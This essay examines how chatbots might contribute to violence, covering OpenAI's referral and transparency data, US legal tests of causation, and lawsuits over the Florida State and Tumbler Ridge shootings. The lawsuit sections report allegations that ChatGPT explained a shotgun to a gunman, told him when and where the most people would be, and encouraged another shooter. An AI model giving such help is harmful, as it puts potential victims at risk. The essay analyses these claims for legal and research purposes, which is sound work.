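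OpenAI says these referrals help disrupt violent plots and links to two news reports as support. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss a plan to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities. The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. IT之家 reported that police also had only the user's messages in the Florida case of the man who threatened his former girlfriend. A user's messages may be enough to justify a warning, but judging the chatbot's influence requires reading its replies too.

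Companies can publish regular figures when they have to. US law requires them to report child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. The same page lists 28 emergency government requests for data, up from 10 in the previous six months. OpenAI may file several reports about one user, so the number of reports may exceed the number of users. A count of violence referrals would also need to distinguish reports from people.

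Other companies' referrals are even less clear. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) counts two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic reported a user's conversation to the police, and finds no published threshold for doing so. Staffing also affects the totals. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with disturbing messages. A company that hired more reviewers might refer more users even if its users were no more dangerous than before.

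OpenAI's first Community Safety Report will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing referrals by country, bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. The last number will soon matter more, because ChatGPT is due to start ending chats in which someone keeps fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause accounts after several such chats. The number of violent messages will then fall simply because the conversations stop. To find out whether violence falls too, researchers would need police or hospital data and would have to check whether the users had moved to another chatbot.

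Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, recommend that AI companies, social media platforms, researchers and violence prevention practitioners share signals of extremist misuse. This could help companies spot a banned user who opens an account on another service. But if companies exchanged the names of suspected users, one reviewer's mistake could put an innocent person under suspicion on several services.

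Privacy law limits what companies and researchers can share. European law gives special protection to information about health and criminal offences, and conversations about delusions or violent plans may contain both. It still permits research under safeguards. The Danish researchers could read patients' notes without asking for consent, but could not share the data, describe individual cases or give exact numbers for categories with fewer than five patients. These limits make it especially hard to publish details about the rarest outcomes, including violence.

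Companies also have financial reasons not to investigate their chatbots' effects too closely. Harrison Dupré counted more than 50 consumer harm and wrongful death suits against OpenAI, and an internal finding that an update increased threats would help the plaintiffs. If companies can choose which results to release, the public may see mainly the reassuring ones. Regulators could reduce this problem by prescribing the measurements in advance and requiring companies to publish every result. The European Union already prescribes templates for content moderation data, which accompany OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*. A similar template for violence could require the number of users, flags, reviews, bans and referrals for each model version, and the dates when the company changed its model, filter or threshold.

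## What must be proved in court, and how does that differ from scientific proof?

A court has to decide each lawsuit on the evidence the two sides bring, while a researcher can wait for better data before deciding whether chatbots contribute to violence. The court also decides a narrower question, which is whether a particular company should pay particular people for a particular injury. In a typical negligence suit, the plaintiff has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the harm. A company can therefore win even if its chatbot contributed to an attack, for instance because it owed the victims no duty.

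### The legal tests for cause

American courts usually start with the but-for test, under which the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. If OpenAI's alleged fault is that ChatGPT answered a question it should have refused, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if ChatGPT had refused, not with a world without chatbots. The plaintiff only has to show that the particular victim would not have suffered the injury, not that the attacker would never have attacked anyone.

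The but-for test gives the wrong answer when two causes would each have been enough alone. If two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house, each could argue that the other's fire would have burned it down anyway, and both would escape liability. Many courts therefore ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In California, the factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Except in cases like the two fires, conduct generally doesn't count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

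The suit by Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the Florida State University shooting, shows how much causation depends on which conduct one considers. In the complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Joshi's lawyers call ChatGPT's design defects a substantial factor because the gunman, Phoenix Ikner, relied on ChatGPT's guidance. But they also allege that the shotgun ChatGPT had just explained to him failed to fire, and that he went back to his car for a handgun. The advice about the shotgun can hardly have caused Chabba's death, unless it gave Ikner the confidence to begin the attack.

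Joshi has a stronger argument about place and time. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT told Ikner when and where he would find the most people. Chabba was on campus for work, so if Ikner had chosen another hour, he might have shot someone else.

### Foreseeability and the attacker's own choice

A defendant is not liable merely because their conduct put someone where an injury happened at the moment it happened. In an old Pennsylvania case, a tram driver's speeding put him under a tree just as it fell, and the court held that his speeding was not a legal cause of his injury. The harm usually has to be the kind that made the conduct wrongful. Joshi could answer that telling a would-be gunman when a building is busiest is wrongful because it risks a higher death toll.

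Ikner's decision to shoot is another obstacle. Courts often used to treat a criminal's deliberate choice as breaking the causal link between an earlier wrong and the harm. Now they more commonly ask whether the crime was foreseeable. A hotel that doesn't fix a broken lock on a guest's door may be liable if an intruder attacks the guest, because locks are meant to keep intruders out.

OpenAI argues that it could not have known what Ikner planned, Law360 reports. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) contends that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously reveal murderous intent. That may be true of many of the individual questions, but Joshi's lawyers argue that the conversations as a whole would have led "any thinking human" to expect an attack. A jury would have to judge this from what Ikner had typed before the shooting,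 without letting its knowledge of the shooting affect how it reads those messages.

The company also says it had no duty to warn. American law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, but there are exceptions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that psychotherapists may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. A duty can also arise when a defendant voluntarily takes on protecting others. Joshi's lawyers rely on the second exception, writing that OpenAI's parent body "voluntarily undertook a duty of care to humanity". A general mission statement is a weak basis for a duty to Chabba. OpenAI's practice of reviewing dangerous accounts and referring some to the police is a more specific basis, though courts may hesitate to punish a company for having a review system that others lack.

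OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the Tumbler Ridge attack, because its staff reviewed the attacker's account eight months beforehand. The company can still argue that its staff saw disturbing conversations but no specific plan.

### More likely than not

A civil plaintiff has to persuade the jury that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal case, which Florida's attorney general has been investigating, would require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

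Scientists often call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. That figure is not the probability that the effect is real, so the 5% threshold is not a stricter version of the civil standard. A small study can miss the threshold even though the effect is probably real, and a large one can pass it because of confounding. Civil courts also accept many errors in order to reach decisions. If 100 plaintiffs each had a 60% chance of being right about cause, juries that followed the civil standard would find for all of them on that point and be wrong in about 40 cases.

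A federal judge must decide whether a scientific expert's testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a Supreme Court case about birth defects, directs judges to consider factors such as whether a method can be tested, how often it is wrong and whether other scientists accept it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls the expert must show it is more likely than not that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied.

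In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let a trial judge reject experts who had relied on studies of tumours in infant mice to explain an electrician's lung cancer. An expert who relied on tests with simulated users to explain Ikner's decision to shoot would face a similar objection. A psychiatrist who had read Ikner's complete log and medical records would have a better basis for an opinion about his state of mind, but would still need a reliable way to rule out other explanations.

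Courts can decide some claims without scientific studies. For example, to decide whether Ikner used an answer from ChatGPT, a court can look at the chat log, the police timeline and perhaps his own testimony.

### From a group study to a single case

Lawyers sometimes use group studies to estimate the probability that an exposure caused one person's illness. The same arithmetic could apply to attacks. Suppose a million men with a certain kind of chatbot use commit 30 attacks, and a million similar men without it commit 10. The relative risk (RR), which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people, is 3. About 10 of the 30 attacks would have been expected anyway, so 20 of them, or two-thirds, are excess. In general:

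excess share among exposed cases = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

| RR | Excess share |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |

The share is more than half when the RR exceeds 2, so some courts have asked for evidence of a doubled risk. When *Daubert* returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the judges required evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Other courts treat a doubled risk as one piece of evidence among several.

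The data may not support the precision that the threshold implies. The case-control study proposed earlier might find an odds ratio of 2 with an interval of 1.2 to 3.2. Treating that as an RR gives an excess share of 50%, with a range of 17% to 69%, so both sides could cite the same study.

The excess share can also be lower than the true probability of causation. Suppose that ten men in a group would attack each year, and that a chatbot makes the attacks due in the first year happen immediately and all later attacks happen a year early. In the first year there are 20 attacks instead of 10, so the RR is 2 and the formula gives 50%, although the chatbot hastened all 20. In the second year there are 10 attacks with or without the chatbot, so the RR is 1 and the formula gives zero, although the chatbot hastened all 10.

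An exposure that provokes some attacks and prevents others causes the same problem. If chatbots dissuaded 20 of 100 men who would have attacked and provoked 20 others, there would still be 100 attacks and the RR would be 1, even though chatbots had caused a fifth of those attacks. The formula can also overestimate the chatbots' role, because confounding can raise the RR even when they caused no attacks.

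The formula can't yet be applied to chatbots and violence because nobody has published the comparison between attackers and similar people who did not attack that is needed to estimate an RR. Even a sound RR would average over very different people and chatbots. In the earlier example, heavy use doubled the risk only for vulnerable people, and the average RR was about 1.7, which corresponds to an excess share of 41%. That share would be too low for a vulnerable attacker and too high for any other attacker.

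### Where the lawsuits stand

By early December 2026, no jury had decided whether ChatGPT caused either shooting. Joshi filed suit in federal court in Tallahassee on May 10, and a survivor, Reese Gourley, brought the federal suit that Sutton reported in August. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's case. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports Joshi's response that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. Joshi's lawyers also expect OpenAI to invoke Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. They argue that it does not apply because ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's own product.

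Florida has separately sued to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside safeguards, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court, according to Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The suit includes consumer-protection claims, which a state can generally win by showing that a company misled its customers, without proving that the product caused a shooting.

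Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims against OpenAI and Sam Altman over the shooting. In mid-September the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss them, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. Its lawyers wrote that the shooting involves the province's "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools", as quoted in Weichel (2026), *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The list supports the argument about location, but it also suggests which other causes OpenAI might name at a trial. If the cases moved, the plaintiffs would still have to prove cause, since Canadian courts normally use the but-for test as well.

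British Columbia announced its own suit on September 21. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the province filed in California because that is where OpenAI decided not to report the attacker (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The province wants compensation for its costs and a court order changing how the company responds to threats of violence (TechSpot, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

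### Encouraging an attack and failing to report one

Harrison Dupré reports that the 30 newer Tumbler Ridge lawsuits accuse OpenAI of giving the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement" and of failing to alert the police. Only the first claim requires evidence that the conversations affected her.

The words "substantial assistance" come from the law on aiding and abetting, under which a defendant normally has to know about the wrongdoing. OpenAI's staff reviewed the shooter's first account, but the most damaging advice reported in the press came from her second, which OpenAI says it found only after the attack. The plaintiffs would therefore have to show that what employees learned in June 2025 was enough, or persuade a court that the company knew whatever its software had processed. Negligence and product liability claims do not require actual knowledge of the attack.

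The claim over the failure to report depends on what the police would have done. British Columbia's lawyers write that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". To prove causation, they will have to show that a call probably would have prevented it. Suppose there was a 90% chance that police would have followed up a report, a 70% chance that they would then have recognized a serious danger, a 60% chance that they would then have got her into treatment or removed the guns she later used, and a 60% chance that this would still have protected people eight months later. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all four happening is only about 23%.

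These percentages are invented, and a report might have worked in other ways, for example by alerting her family. The plaintiffs need evidence about the whole sequence, such as how the RCMP handled similar reports and what powers it had. A modest reduction in risk may be an excellent reason for a company to call the police but not enough to win a lawsuit. In *Gooding v. University Hospital* (1984), a medical negligence case, Florida's highest court refused to let a family recover damages for the loss of a less-than-even chance of survival.

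"Failure to warn" also has a different meaning in product liability. Joshi's lawyers make it a separate count, which concerns warning users and the public about ChatGPT's dangers. They say such warnings "would have reduced the risk" by helping others notice and intervene. But an on-screen notice would be unlikely to have stopped Ikner, and it is hard to identify who would have read it and acted. A claim that someone should have alerted the police about him is more specific, but any alert would have had to come well before his last question, which he asked only minutes before the shooting.

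### What a ruling, a settlement or a verdict establishes

When a judge refuses to dismiss a suit, the ruling usually means only that the plaintiff would have a valid claim if the alleged facts were true. Futurism reported that a federal judge in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss claims against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, Sewell Setzer III. The judge did not decide what had caused his death. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment bars such suits and that product liability law does not cover a service like its own, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The ruling was important for the law on chatbots, and the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped to bring the case, called it "truly historic".

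Some rulings have even less to do with cause. In April 2026 a judge let the estate of Soelberg, the Connecticut man who killed his mother, continue a federal suit against OpenAI while his mother's estate sued in a state court. The judge did so because of "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). A dismissal can also leave the question of cause open. If the California court sends the Tumbler Ridge cases to Canada, or holds that OpenAI had no duty to warn, it will not have found that ChatGPT was harmless.

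A settlement is an agreement about money, usually without an admission of fault. A company that thinks it has a 10% chance of losing $50 million and expects to spend $3 million on a trial could sensibly pay up to $8 million to settle, even though it thinks it would probably win. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Setzer's family, so no jury in that case weighed the evidence about cause. A refusal to settle is no better as evidence of cause. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the newer Tumbler Ridge lawsuits were OpenAI's fault for leaving mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), but a company might leave mediation because of the price, the publicity or the number of other plaintiffs watching.

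A verdict for a plaintiff after a trial is stronger evidence, because both sides have questioned the witnesses and the jury must have found that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. It still applies only to one attack, one product and one set of evidence. A verdict for the company might mean that the jury rejected the claim that its conduct caused the harm, or that the jury never reached that question. Judges can make verdicts more informative by asking jurors separate questions about duty, fault and cause for each claim. If jurors also divide fault into percentages, those figures show how they assigned blame, so a finding that OpenAI was 20% at fault would not mean that ChatGPT caused 20% of the shooting.

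### What researchers could learn from the logs

Lawsuits may help researchers more through the records they uncover than through their verdicts. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant records, plaintiffs can seek complete conversations, reviewers' notes and the results of a company's internal experiments. Discovery could also show when the person began using the chatbot and when they first wrote about violence, two dates that are missing from most known cases.

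Sharma said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge logs. A court later ordered the release of most of them on December 8, which will let outsiders check the published excerpts and read ChatGPT's replies in sequence. But much of what parties obtain in discovery stays confidential, and a settlement can keep it that way. Courts could let independent researchers study such records under strict privacy rules, and could require companies to preserve whole accounts, not just the passages the parties quote.

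The logs of people involved in lawsuits still lack a comparison group. Courts have sometimes ordered companies to produce ordinary users' conversations as well. In the copyright litigation by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A random sample of conversations could show how often ChatGPT agrees with a grievance or answers a question about weapons, but tracing how one person changed over eight months requires all of that person's conversations in order. A history that long is much harder to make anonymous.
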